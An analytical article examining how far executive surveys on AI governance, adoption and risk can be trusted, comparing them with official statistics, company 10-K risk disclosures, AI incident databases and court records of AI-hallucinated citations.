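The publisher of a survey with many questions can choose from many possible headlines. EY asked about ten measures and mentions at least eight possible benefits of AI, including innovation, productivity and employee satisfaction. That allows at least 80 comparisons between a measure and a benefit. If none of the measures had any effect, about four in 80 comparisons would still pass the usual 5% test for statistical significance by chance.

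EY says it found the link after it "dug deeper into the data", and its article highlights real-time monitoring and oversight committees. Chance is unlikely to explain the monitoring results. If 70% of the companies had monitoring, the largest of 80 differences produced by chance alone would rarely exceed about 12 points, while the estimated gaps are about 15 points for revenue growth and 21 for cost savings. Still, choosing the most striking results tends to exaggerate the typical benefit of a measure.

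Some of the smaller differences in the survey on AI agents could be due to chance. For example, 60% of organisations with the full controls put their efficiency gains into new products, services or business models, compared with 50% of the others. With only about 105 respondents in the first group, random sampling alone could produce a gap of nearly ten points.

### High performers with more problems

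In McKinsey's 2025 survey, the 109 "high performers", the respondents who reported the most value from AI, protected themselves against more risks than other respondents but were also more likely to report negative consequences. This doesn't fit the claim that better-governed companies have fewer problems. According to Aktagon's *Most Organizations Still Pilot AI While High Performers Scale Through Workflow Redesign* (2025), the difference in negative consequences was clearest for intellectual property infringement and regulatory compliance. The high performers also had twice as many uses for AI.

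Mitchell (2025), in *McKinsey report shows AI interest but slow scaling*, quotes an explanation from Alexander Sukharevsky, a senior partner at McKinsey, who argues that these companies are more ambitious and so are likely to use AI in "mission-critical contexts that require sensitive monitoring". This is plausible, since a company that lets AI set prices or approve loans has more to lose than one that uses it to summarise meetings. A fairer comparison would count problems per use of AI, weighted by how much each use matters.

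Closer monitoring could also raise the number of reported problems. Suppose two companies would each have 100 AI errors a year. One has no monitoring, and notices and reports ten of them. The other installs a system that prevents half of its errors and detects 80% of the remaining 50, so it reports 40, four times as many as the first company, despite having half as many errors.

These explanations make it harder to test the firms' argument. If fewer problems show that governance works, and more problems show that a company is ambitious or watchful, no number of reported problems could count against governance. Asking whether a company has had any problem at all is even less useful, because 99% of respondents in the survey on AI agents reported at least one problem or near miss that needed intervention. EY did not assess how serious these were.

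### The best case for governance

The results on harm support the firms' reading better than the results on revenue do. Larger companies have more AI systems that can fail and probably more controls, so size alone should lead companies with many controls to report larger losses. EY found the opposite, both for the number of risks experienced and for losses above $10 million. Common-source bias could still explain these results, because an executive whose company has just lost $10 million is likely to judge its controls harshly.

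The agent survey asked about an outcome closer to the purpose of controls, which is whether companies stopped agents' incorrect actions from taking effect. Among organisations that had seen an agent take an incorrect action, 77% of those with the full controls said they had stopped every such action, compared with 62% of the others, according to EconoTimes. Controls could explain this difference, because a company that detects a wrong payment order within seconds can cancel it before the money leaves. Better detection should also make it harder to claim a perfect record, because the company finds more errors that it has to stop.

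Governance could raise revenue indirectly by making managers willing to use AI for more valuable work. In the same survey, 54% of respondents with the full controls were willing to let agents handle financial transactions without prior human approval, compared with 33% of the others. For regulatory filings, the figures were 46% and 24%. Removing the approval step may save considerable staff time, but errors that the controls miss can then do more damage. The willingness may also have come before the controls, since a company that wants to give its agents more freedom has a reason to build them.

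Even if governance helps the companies that have it, others may not gain enough to cover the cost. An organisation must make $500 million in yearly operating profit for 5% of it to equal the $25 million in McKinsey's comparison. That 5% is the contribution of all the organisation's AI, and responsible AI can account for only part of it. Controls also take time. EconoTimes mentions an IBM survey in which 75% of respondents said that governance, risk or compliance had delayed AI-driven action.

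The evidence suggests that some controls probably prevent some losses, but it gives little reason to believe that installing real-time monitoring could raise a company's chance of cost savings by 65%.

### A study that could settle it

A better study would follow companies before and after they adopt a control and compare them with similar companies that don't. McKinsey could start with the 552 people who answered its survey on AI use in both 2025 and 2026. It could test whether results improved more at organisations that introduced human checks on AI output between the two rounds than at the rest. This would help establish whether the checks or the better results came first, but the same people would still be reporting both.

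A study of governance would be more reliable if it used records rather than opinions. *How Organizations Use AI* shows that researchers can combine adoption dates with company accounts, and a governance study could combine company accounts with the date each company switched on its monitoring. Independent reviewers could measure errors by checking random samples of AI decisions, of the same size at every company, so that the count would not depend on how well a company monitors itself.

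For example, reviewers might examine claims decisions at 200 insurers, half of which introduce monitoring in January. Costly errors at those insurers fall from 20 to 12 per 10,000 claims over the year. At the other insurers they fall from 20 to 17, perhaps because the AI models have improved. The estimated effect of monitoring is the difference between the two changes:

(20 − 12) − (20 − 17) = 5 fewer errors per 10,000 claims.

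The calculation assumes that errors would have fallen equally in both groups without monitoring. That would be wrong if the adopters had also hired better managers that year. Researchers can check whether the groups followed the same trend in earlier years, or look for cases where someone other than the companies decided which adopted first. *Forecasting financial distress in dynamic environments* (2025) describes studies that use regional AI programmes in this way to isolate the effect of AI investment on company performance. Researchers could do the same with a law that required monitoring in some places before others.

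A large insurer could get a clearer answer by randomly choosing 20 of its 40 claims offices to introduce monitoring a year before the rest. Because the choice would be random, neither the offices' size nor their earlier success could systematically favour one group. The insurer could then weigh the money saved on errors against the cost of the monitoring and any delays to claims.

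## Who answers the surveys, and how far their answers can be trusted

A survey of executives can mislead if the respondents are unrepresentative, too few, poorly informed or unwilling to answer candidly. A larger sample helps only when there are too few respondents, and careful wording and a fair list of answer options solve none of these problems.

### Panels and client lists

Survey firms can't draw a random sample of the executives who know how their company uses AI, because nobody has a list of them all. Instead, the firms ask the people they can reach. Contractors such as Censuswide use opt-in panels, McKinsey has its own panel, and other firms write to their clients.

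People on an opt-in panel have time for surveys and usually want the reward. McKinsey's panel offers early results and webcasts, which probably attract managers already interested in the subjects. A consultancy's survey of its own clients will overstate how common AI failures are in business if many of those clients hired it after an AI project went wrong, and may understate it if they hired it because they take controls seriously.

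The people invited then choose whether to reply, and a manager whose company has no AI may well ignore a survey about AI. Tinkoff and colleagues report how many people answered McKinsey's 2026 survey (1,719) but not how many were invited, so readers can't calculate a response rate.

The sample was also more senior than McKinsey's phrase "participants at all levels" suggests. Of the 1,490 respondents who used AI in their own work and gave their role, 72% were top executives or senior managers.

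### What weighting by GDP can't correct

McKinsey weights survey responses by each country's share of world GDP. This corrects for differences in response rates between countries, but not between kinds of company within a country.

Suppose a country has 1,000 companies and 400 of them use AI. A consultancy invites all 1,000 to take a survey, and 20% of the users reply but only 5% of the rest. It receives 80 answers from users and 30 from non-users, so it estimates that 73% of companies use AI, although the true share is 40%. Weighting by GDP multiplies all 110 answers by the same number, which leaves the estimate at 73%. If AI use and response rates are the same in every country, the world estimate will also be 73%, whatever weight the consultancy gives each country.

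To correct the error, the firm would have to give AI users less weight, which requires knowing how many companies really use AI. It could at least weight responses by company size and industry, for which many countries have official figures. The only weighting Tinkoff and colleagues mention is by GDP.

Weighting also makes a result less precise. A standard formula gives the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted answers that would be just as precise:

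*n*(effective) = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights).

In the invented two-country example at the start, 200 people in country A supplied a quarter of the result and 100 people in country B supplied three quarters. Each answer from A therefore had a weight of 0.00125 and each answer from B a weight of 0.0075. Under the formula, weighting reduces the firm's 300 answers to an effective sample of about 168, a loss of almost half.

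### AI use in official statistics

Government surveys of companies' AI use offer a check on McKinsey's sample. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 89% of respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one business function. The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. For 21 September to 4 October 2026, 24.6% said yes, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

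According to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), the bureau selects 1.2 million businesses a year and surveys them in groups of 200,000. Each of the last four rounds of 2025 brought in answers from about one business in ten, or roughly 20,000, so the official figures also depend on who replies. But the bureau knows which businesses it asked and can compare those that answered with those that didn't.

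Company size explains part of the gap. About 95% of US firms have fewer than 50 employees, whereas 36% of McKinsey's respondents worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) averaged the bureau's results for each company size over six survey rounds up to early October. AI use was 40.7% at businesses with at least 250 employees and between 21% and 24% in every size group below 50 employees.

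European figures follow the same pattern. In 2025, around 20% of EU enterprises with at least ten employees used AI, according to Eurostat figures in Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). Namirial, a software company, gives 55% for large enterprises and 17% for small ones. Ireland's statistics office, the CSO, found 57.7% and 17.2%.

| Survey | Who is counted | Share using AI |
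|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, May to June 2026 | Respondents in 97 countries, 36% of them at organisations with revenue above $1 billion | 89% |
| US Census Bureau, September to October 2026 | US businesses | 24.6% |
| US Census Bureau, average of six rounds to October 2026 | US businesses with at least 250 employees | 40.7% |
| Eurostat, 2025 | EU enterprises with at least ten employees | 20% |
| Eurostat, 2025 | Large EU enterprises | 55% |

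Size can't explain the whole gap. Even if all of McKinsey's respondents at billion-dollar organisations worked for AI users, 83% of the other respondents would have to work for one too. That is twice the Census Bureau's figure for AI use among businesses with at least 250 employees.

Survey results also depend on what counts as AI. A European Commission survey in October 2026 asked small and mid-sized companies about AI together with "algorithmic management", meaning software that helps managers with tasks such as scheduling. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) reports that 42% used such tools, about twice Eurostat's figure for AI alone.

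The official US figure may also be too low. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked only about AI in "producing goods or services". Allen suggests that businesses accustomed to the old question may still think only of substantial uses. A Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of senior executives came much closer to McKinsey's result. It estimated that in late 2025, 78% of US workers were at firms that had adopted AI, while the Census Bureau's figure was 18% of firms.

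Allen attributes most of this difference to firm size, because the Atlanta survey counts a firm with 10,000 workers a thousand times as heavily as a firm with ten. But when *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, weights the bureau's own data by employment, the share rises only from 18% to 32%, less than a quarter of the way to 78%. Most of the difference must therefore come from something else, such as who answers and what they count as using AI. McKinsey's panel may be unusual, but executives elsewhere also report far more AI use than the Census Bureau finds.

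Payment records don't rely on self-reports, but they can still have sampling problems. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) cites data from Ramp, a company that handles business spending, in which 55.9% of US businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026. Ramp's customers aren't a random sample of companies either.

Survey results on AI harm may not apply to companies in general. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 51% of respondents at organisations using AI reported a negative consequence from it. If the same were true of the 24.6% of US businesses that use AI, about 13% of all US businesses would have had one.

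Gallagher's sample also looks unusual. According to its press release, 46% of the businesses surveyed had appointed an AI ethics officer. Either these businesses were far ahead of the average company, or many respondents gave the title to a colleague whose main job is something else.

### False respondents and language models

Survey panels pay people to answer, which gives some members a reason to claim a job they don't have. This is a particular problem in surveys of executives, because so few people are executives.

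Suppose a panel has 100,000 members, and 300 of them are top executives at large companies. If one in 200 of the others pretends to be a top executive, the panel has about 500 impostors. Even if the contractor's checks remove 80% of the impostors and no real executives, the remaining 100 make up a quarter of the sample.

Impostors distort figures on rare events most. If 8% of the real executives have had an AI incident, and the impostors tick yes or no at random, the survey will report

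0.75 × 8% + 0.25 × 50% = 18.5%.

For a question to which half of the real executives would say yes, the impostors would change nothing.

Language models make it harder for checks like Censuswide's to catch impostors. A model can answer forty questions as the finance director of a German retailer, with consistent details and a plausible pause before each answer. It can also write fluent replies to open-ended questions, which used to expose careless respondents. A contractor can still confirm a respondent's job, for example by sending the link to a work email address, but this costs more and makes the survey less anonymous.

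If executives used a model to answer a survey, its answers would probably repeat published material about AI risk, including earlier survey results. If those surveys ranked inaccuracy and cybersecurity first, the model's answers might too, which would make executives' opinions look more stable than they are. It is unclear how often executives answer surveys this way.

### Small groups within large samples

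A survey with a respectable sample can still produce findings that depend on a few dozen people. For example, McKinsey's finding that almost 60% of respondents with an AI incident had "satisfactory or negative views" of the response rests on about 24 of 40 answers. Its margin of error of 15 points comes from the formula for a share *p* of *n* people:

1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*) = 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 40) = 0.15.

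The full breakdown in Stanford HAI's report is less alarming than McKinsey's summary:

| Rating of the organisation's response | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 28% | 18% |
| Good | 39% | 24% |
| Satisfactory | 19% | 32% |
| Needs improvement | 13% | 21% |
| Insufficient | 2% | 5% |

Only 26% of the respondents in 2025 gave one of the two negative ratings. More than half of the people in McKinsey's "almost 60%" had called the response satisfactory. The 2025 percentages exactly match 38 people split 7, 9, 12, 8 and 2 across the ratings, so probably ten people gave a negative rating.

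McKinsey also concludes that confidence has declined, and the data support this. The share of excellent and good ratings fell by 25 points, from 67% to 42%. If about 60 respondents had incidents in the first wave, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than 20 points. The rise in negative ratings, from 15% to 26%, could easily be due to chance. Stanford HAI also reports that the share of affected organisations with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%, which is at the limit of what chance could explain.

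Collecting four times as many answers halves a survey's margin of error, but it doesn't correct for unrepresentative respondents. McKinsey's survey of 1,719 people has a margin of about 2.4 percentage points by the usual formula, yet its figure for AI use is 48 points above the Census Bureau's figure for businesses with at least 250 employees.

### What executives know

Only 12% of executives got full marks in EY's test of controls for five AI risks. EY's article also gives results by role:

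| Role | All five correct |
|---|---|
| Chief information and technology officers | About 25% |
| Chief AI and digital officers | 15% |
| Chief risk officers | 11% |
| Chief executives | 6% |
| Chief operating officers | 6% |
| Chief marketing officers | 3% |

The survey covered ten or eleven roles, with about 90 respondents each on average. In a group that size, a one-point difference can't be distinguished from chance, yet EY stresses that chief risk officers did worse than average by that amount. The technology chiefs' lead is large enough to be real.

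EY's press release describes the result slightly differently. It says that "on average" only 12% answered correctly, which could mean that 12% was the average share of correct answers for each risk. The two readings give very different pictures of the same executives. If 12% got all five right, and each question was equally hard and independent of the others, the chance of a correct answer was

0.12^(1/5) = 65%,

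so a typical executive got about three out of five. On the other reading, the average executive got fewer than one out of five. The article is probably right, because it also gives the technology chiefs' result for all five questions together.

EY decided which answers were correct, and some risks have more than one sensible control. For example, a company can reduce bias in recruitment software by testing the results, changing the data or having a person review each rejection. An executive who chose a reasonable control that EY had matched to another risk would have lost the point.

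In Gallagher's survey, the share of businesses that said they understood AI risks "quite well" or "very well" rose from 77% in 2024 to 93%. EY's results make it hard to treat that 93% as a measure of knowledge, though the two surveys don't strictly contradict each other. The firms asked different people, and a manager may know that chatbots invent facts without knowing which control would help. "Quite well" is also an easy standard to meet. Some of the increase may reflect familiarity with AI tools, since far more of the businesses now use them.

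Executives also can't report problems they never hear about. According to EY, two thirds of companies let employees build their own AI agents in some form, but only half of these companies have a clear view of what their employees build. Among companies that ban the practice, 12% say they can't see whether anyone is doing it.

Few respondents say they don't know. In the trust survey, 87% said their organisation hadn't had an AI incident and only 5% were unsure. Allen reports that 10–11% of respondents to the Census Bureau's survey didn't know whether their business used AI, which should be an easier question. McKinsey's respondents were specialists, but some who answered "no" may only have meant that they hadn't heard of an incident.

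Some respondents report on other people's companies. Gallagher asked insurance professionals about their clients, and one in five said that a client had suffered a loss or made a claim because of AI in the past year. The share of clients affected could be far below 20%, because each professional may have many clients. If each had 50, and the losses were independent, a yearly loss rate of about 0.4% per client would produce the same result.

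### Forecasts compared with outcomes

McKinsey has published a check of one forecast made by its survey respondents. In summer 2025, 32% expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce over the next year. In the 2026 survey, 14% reported that it had. Tinkoff and colleagues conclude that the earlier expectations were overstated. Less than a year passed between the two surveys, however, so some of the cuts may have come later.

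Respondents haven't become more cautious in their predictions. In 2026, 39% expected AI to reduce their workforce in the coming year. If the actual share falls short of the expected share by the same proportion as before, about 17% will report a reduction in 2027.

Even the 14% may be too high. The Census Bureau asked businesses how AI had affected their total employment over the past six months. From November 2025 to February 2026, 2.0% reported a decrease, 2.3% an increase and 95.7% no change (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). These are probably shares of the businesses that use AI, because when the bureau first asked the question two years earlier, 5.4% reported a change but only about 5% of all businesses used AI. Doubling the 2.0% to cover a full year gives about 4%, well below McKinsey's figure. Company size doesn't explain the difference, because Tabarrok found similar answers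 from small and large businesses.

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, found a similar gap between experience and expectation. They surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten reported no effect from AI on employment or productivity at their firm in the past three years, but on average the executives predicted that AI would raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three. Employees expected AI to raise employment by 0.5%.

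Businesses are better at predicting whether they will use AI than how it will affect them. A manager can decide to buy an AI tool but has much less control over its effects on the business. TechInformed describes a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis that compares businesses' plans with what they reported six months later. In late 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026. Forecasts made in 2023 were too high.

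Risk surveys mostly ask about effects. For example, at least half of the businesses in Gallagher's survey saw job insecurity and strikes as possible effects of AI. McKinsey's check suggests that such an answer is a sign of concern, not an estimate of how many companies will have a strike.

### Commercial interest and the wish to look good

Advisory firms gain from results that make AI look risky but manageable, because clients have little reason to buy advice if they see no danger or think AI is hopeless. EY presents its loss figures and knowledge test, then recommends training senior executives. Gallagher's article discusses AI errors and weak controls, then gaps in existing insurance policies and the new cover that insurers may offer.

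A firm can influence a survey's result by ordinary, lawful means, such as choosing the questions, the respondents and the headline, so its interest in the result is not evidence that it has falsified anything. Firms also do not always have an interest in causing alarm. Gallagher put the 82% of respondents who reported positive effects in the title of its press release, and mentioned errors and data protection later.

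Results that go against the publisher's interest deserve more trust. McKinsey is paid to help companies introduce AI, yet Tinkoff and colleagues report that only 37% of respondents attribute any operating profit to AI, about the same as a year earlier. However, McKinsey also uses this result to argue that companies should transform themselves more thoroughly.

Respondents usually have an interest in understating harm. A head of AI governance who reports five incidents may seem to be admitting their own failure, and an executive who approved a large AI budget has little reason to call it a mistake. Respondents may also sincerely remember successes better than failures. These biases would make the figures too low for incidents and too high for controls.

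Allen suggests that, when asked about AI use, staff may once have hidden it because their companies were worried about security, whereas senior leaders may now feel pressure to report it as a sign of efficiency. This pressure could also lead them to exaggerate AI's benefits, which would add to the common-source bias in comparisons of governance and results.

The publisher benefits from alarming results and respondents from reassuring ones. These biases may partly cancel out, but nobody knows by how much, and they affect different figures. Respondents' wish to look good probably most affects answers to plain questions such as "Has your organisation had an AI incident?", while the publisher's interest most affects what the firm counts as a loss.

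### Anonymity and repeated surveys

The firms have reasonable replies to some of these criticisms. EY's 2025 survey was anonymous, and McKinsey's panel members don't have to name their employer, so an executive can admit a loss without fear that a journalist or regulator will connect it with the company. But anonymity doesn't prevent mistaken answers, and readers can't check the answers against the company's records. Anonymity may also hide that two respondents work for the same company.

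Repeating a survey helps to measure change, even if the sample is biased. If it overstates AI incidents by 20 points every year, the increase from one year to the next will still be right. This works only while the questions and the kind of respondent stay the same. When the Census Bureau widened its question in November 2025, the reported rate of AI use in manufacturing rose by 159%, according to Allen, although manufacturers hadn't suddenly adopted that much more AI. McKinsey's series on AI use also combines several definitions. In 2017, a company counted as using AI only if it did so in a core part of its business or at scale, whereas regular use in one function is now enough.

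McKinsey's 552 repeat respondents make it possible to check the second condition. A change in the mix of respondents between 2025 and 2026 could by itself have made the share reporting job cuts fall short of the forecast. Tinkoff and colleagues therefore looked separately at the people who answered both times, and found that their results "fully reflected" those of the whole sample. This is good evidence that a change in the sample didn't cause the gap between 32% and 14%.

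The answers of the 552 people who took both surveys aren't evidence that either sample represents companies in general. These people came from the same panel as everyone else, and they may be even more interested in AI than people who answered once. They make up 28% of the 1,993 participants in 2025, and the other 72% may have had different experiences. McKinsey could make the group's answers more useful by publishing how many of those who predicted a cut later reported one, because the overall shares don't show whether the 14% who reported a cut had expected it.

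### What a survey report should publish

The most useful thing a firm can publish is its full questionnaire, with every answer option and definition in the order respondents saw them. Without it, readers can't tell how EY asked about losses or what BSI meant by a failure.

McKinsey's article doesn't define an AI incident, but a footnote in Stanford HAI's report gives the definition, taken from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. An incident must have led to injury or harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or certain legal duties, or harm to property, communities or the environment. If respondents saw this definition before they answered, many wrong chatbot answers and failed agents wouldn't have counted. That would explain much of the difference between McKinsey's 8% and the far higher figures from IBM and BSI.

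A report should also include:

- how the firm or its contractor found the respondents, how many people it invited and how many replied
- what it did to confirm their jobs, and how many answers it rejected
- the number of people behind each percentage, including those who answered "don't know"
- the weights, and the main results without them
- results by company size and by the respondent's role
- who paid for the survey, and whether the firm sells a product that the questions concern

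Firms already publish some of this information. Tinkoff and colleagues print the number of respondents under most of their charts, and EY gives its sample size and the minimum revenue of the companies in it.

The Census Bureau publishes its questionnaire and a spreadsheet of results by company size. While using the spreadsheet to recalculate the figures, Willison noticed that the bureau had changed the question again. Since 19 October 2026, because of a presidential executive order, it has asked businesses whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". Because the questionnaire is public, readers can see that the new wording may be the reason if reported use jumps or falls in the next results.

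## How the surveys compare with company filings and records of events

Executives risk nothing by giving a wrong answer to a survey, but a listed US company has to take more care over Form 10-K, the annual report it files with the US financial markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In the form's "risk factors" section, the company must describe the most significant risks to its business or its shares. According to *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, false or incomplete filings can lead to SEC enforcement, lawsuits from investors or criminal charges.

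### AI risks in annual reports

The Conference Board, a US non-profit research organisation, counts how many companies in the S&P 500, an index of about 500 of the largest US companies, disclose an AI risk in their 10-Ks. CFO Brew's *72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI risks on 10-Ks* (2025) gives the share as 12% in 2023 and 58% in 2024. The Conference Board has published two figures for 2025. Its October 2025 press release, *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures*, gives 72%, while *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges*, published in April 2026, gives 83%.

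Both figures are for 2025, but the first covers 10-Ks available by 15 August and the second uses data as of December. Some companies file between those dates. Disney's and Visa's financial years end in late September, for example, so neither could have filed its 2025 report by August.

Going from 72% to 83% takes about 55 more companies. Late filers could supply most of them if the 72% is a share of the whole index, with companies that had not yet filed counted as disclosing nothing. Journal of Accountancy's *Reputation, security, compliance* (2025) instead describes it as 72% of "reporting companies", which suggests that it leaves out the late filers. In that case, about 40% of the index would still have had to file in mid-August, and every one of those companies would have had to disclose an AI risk:

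0.6 × 72% + 0.4 × 100% = 83%.

That is far too many late filers, because most large US companies end their financial year in December and file by March. Either the 72% is a share of all 500 companies, or the Conference Board changed how it classifies filings. So the difference between the two figures is not good evidence that more companies became worried about AI in late 2025.

The Conference Board also defines AI broadly. According to CFO Brew, the definition includes robotics and automation, so a manufacturer that warns investors about faulty robots could be counted as disclosing an AI risk. From 2023 to 2025, the number of companies disclosing an AI risk rose from 8 to 48 in the industrial sector, from 14 to 63 in finance and from 5 to 47 in health care.

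*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* covers smaller companies too. For the paper, researchers at Maastricht University searched over 30,000 filings from more than 7,000 companies for terms such as "machine learning" and "chatbot". The share of companies that mentioned AI among their risk factors rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. Most filings for 2024 reached the SEC in early 2025, so the best comparison for the 43% is the Conference Board's 72% for 2025. Differences in company size probably explain most of the gap.

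Companies wrote little about these risks, averaging 2.7 sentences each for 2024. About a quarter of all companies (26%) mentioned AI as a risk but not in the description of their business. Some of them may fear rivals or criminals using AI, and others may simply have added a standard warning.

The researchers also read 444 sentences about AI risk from 50 companies' filings. They found vague, all-purpose wording in every group of companies, but did not measure how much of the text it made up. Large technology companies often blamed possible harm on other people's misuse of AI and rarely on their own systems. None of the 50 companies mentioned environmental harm or job losses from AI, both of which are on McKinsey's list of risks.

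### Why reputation leads in filings

In the Conference Board's 2025 count, 38% of S&P 500 companies disclosed a reputational risk from AI, 20% a cybersecurity risk and about one in eight a legal or regulatory risk. In the executive surveys, errors or security came first rather than reputation.

The Conference Board's own survey of executives differs from its count of filings. For the April 2026 release, the organization asked 130 executives, mostly from US public companies, which AI risks were most significant to their company. Cybersecurity and data breaches came first at 58%, followed by privacy (33%), operational and implementation risk (28%), and legal liability (27%). A random sample of 130 has a margin of error of nearly nine points, so the lead for cybersecurity is clear but the order of the other three is not. The release includes no figure for reputation, which either scored lower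 or was not an option.

Part of the explanation is how the Conference Board sorts the filings. Its reputational category has about 190 companies. Of these, 45 warned that AI projects might disappoint, 42 that tools used by customers might make mistakes, and 24 that they might mishandle private data. In the executive survey, implementation and privacy were separate answers. Without these three groups, the reputational category would have 79 companies, or 16% of the index, assuming no company belonged to two of the groups. Reputation would then rank behind cybersecurity.

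The count also seems to record only the main theme of most filings. The published shares for reputation, cybersecurity, law, intellectual property, privacy and technology adoption add up to about 80%, and 72% of companies disclosed any AI risk, so the average company that disclosed one appears in only 1.1 of these categories. The Maastricht researchers labelled every sentence and found that many companies mentioned several kinds of risk. Legal risks were the most widely disclosed in their sample, and companies wrote roughly five times as many sentences about them as about reputation.

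Reputation may still deserve a high place in a document for investors, because shareholders mainly care whether customers leave after a data breach, while a security chief has to deal with the breach itself. The Conference Board's *AI and the New Cyber Risk Landscape* (2026) describes reputation as a "transmission channel" through which technical errors, biased results and misuse turn into lost sales and closer scrutiny.

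That publication covers the S&P Europe 350, an index of large European companies. Cybersecurity is the most common AI risk in these companies' annual reports. The Conference Board links European disclosures to new laws. These include the AI Act, which allows fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover, and rules that require banks and other financial companies to manage the risks from their technology suppliers. US companies faced less detailed rules and, in the Conference Board's view, were responding more to investors and the public.

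Companies can also warn about their reputation easily, because a sentence such as "Customers may lose trust in us if our AI makes mistakes" reveals no particular weakness. A plaintiff could quote a more specific admission, such as "we have not tested our lending model for bias", in a lawsuit. In *What Corporate America Fears About AI*, Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2025) point out that many companies warned about being seen to have used AI irresponsibly, rather than about the technology malfunctioning.

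### Why lawyers list risks defensively

Lawyers help write the risk factors, and they have a good reason to include too many, because an extra warning costs almost nothing and could save the company millions if shareholders sue. Suppose a retailer tells investors that AI will save it $50 million next year, but the savings don't arrive, the share price falls, and shareholders sue for fraud. US law has a "safe harbour" for forecasts like this one, which protects a company that gave a meaningful warning about what could make the forecast wrong. If the retailer's 10-K said that its stock-ordering system might not work in all its shops, its lawyers can cite that warning in court.

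Companies also copy from each other. Lee and colleagues, lawyers at the US firm Jones Walker, describe the drafting of risk factors as "inherently defensive" and often influenced by what similar companies have written. They conclude that the filings don't necessarily show what companies see as their greatest risks. Law firms help to spread the wording. Cooley's *The Most Common AI “Risk Factor” Categories* includes a sample sentence for regulatory risk, which says that new AI rules "may impose additional compliance burdens". A company that adapted this sentence would be counted as disclosing a legal risk even if its use of AI hadn't changed.

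However, the law requires companies to disclose only the risks "to which reasonable investors would attach importance", as Ragan's *More companies see new risks to reputation from AI* explains, and a very general warning may not protect a company in court. The Pomerantz Monitor's *The Impact of AI on Corporate Risk Reporting* (2026) says that 11 companies in the Conference Board's study cited reputational risk from AI without giving any cause. It adds that repeating a warning unchanged every year may suggest that the company is presenting something that has already happened as only a possibility. Pomerantz is a law firm that represents investors in such lawsuits, so it has an interest in finding fault with the warnings.

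The Maastricht researchers suggest that fear of liability may also discourage companies from admitting the technical limits of their AI. A 10-K may therefore list many risks but describe few of them frankly. Even a specific warning describes only what could happen, so counting warnings doesn't show how often AI causes harm.

### Incidents in the news

Two public databases collect events involving AI, mainly from news reports. The AI Incident Database indexes "harms or near harms" from AI systems in use, and anybody can submit a report. The OECD's monitor is more automated. It processes articles from Event Registry, a news-tracking service, and can link several articles to one event. It covers hazards as well as incidents, so it can include an event before it has harmed anyone.

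The databases differ greatly in size. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) reports that the AI Incident Database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, the last of which was number 1618. The OECD's monitor listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards in early December, roughly twelve times that number. One of its entries that week was a lawsuit by Icecat, a Dutch data company, which accused OpenAI of training ChatGPT on its product database without permission. The monitor counted the lawsuit as soon as the press reported it, before a court had ruled on the claim.

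Neither total can be converted into a failure rate, because nobody knows how many AI systems companies are running. The OECD instead compares coverage of incidents with all news about AI, and reports that incidents have received more media attention lately but make up a smaller share of that news. This could mean that AI has become safer relative to its use, or only that journalists now write more about AI companies' share prices and new products.

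Collecting cases from the press also leaves out most small failures. Journalists are unlikely to hear about a mistake that staff correct before any customer complains, and a company that settles a dispute can ask the other side to keep it confidential. The press is more likely to report a failure at a famous company than the same failure at a local supplier.

Growing press interest can hide a fall in AI failures. Suppose companies have 10,000 AI failures in one year and the press reports 1% of them, so a database gains 100 entries. The next year, better systems reduce the failures to 8,000, but journalists are more interested and report 2%. The database gains 160 entries, 60% more than the year before, although failures fell by 20%. Later additions also complicate the trend. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns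 that the AI Incident Database keeps updating its numbers for past years.

On the other hand, the databases include harm that no company would report as its own in a filing or an executive survey, such as a fraudster using a cloned voice to rob a pensioner.

### Court cases, fines and insurance claims

The best-known count of court cases involving AI errors, Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, includes only decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on material invented by AI, usually citations of cases that don't exist. The list had 712 cases at the end of 2025, according to *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (Bloomberg Government, 2025), and 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

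The total has more than tripled in eleven months, but new cases seem to be declining. Robert reports 462 new cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin, a French researcher who teaches legal data analysis, attributes most of the decline to better AI models and thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered.

The decline may be smaller than it looks. The four figures for 2026 add up to 1,390. The other 944 cases on the list are from earlier years, which is 232 more than the list contained at the end of 2025. Charlotin has evidently kept finding older decisions, so the counts for the most recent quarters will probably rise as well.

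Most of the US cases have little to do with business. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded the list in October and counted 1,492 US entries, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Of the entries involving lawyers, 158 had a penalty or an award of costs in dollars. The median amount was $3,000 and the largest was about $110,000.

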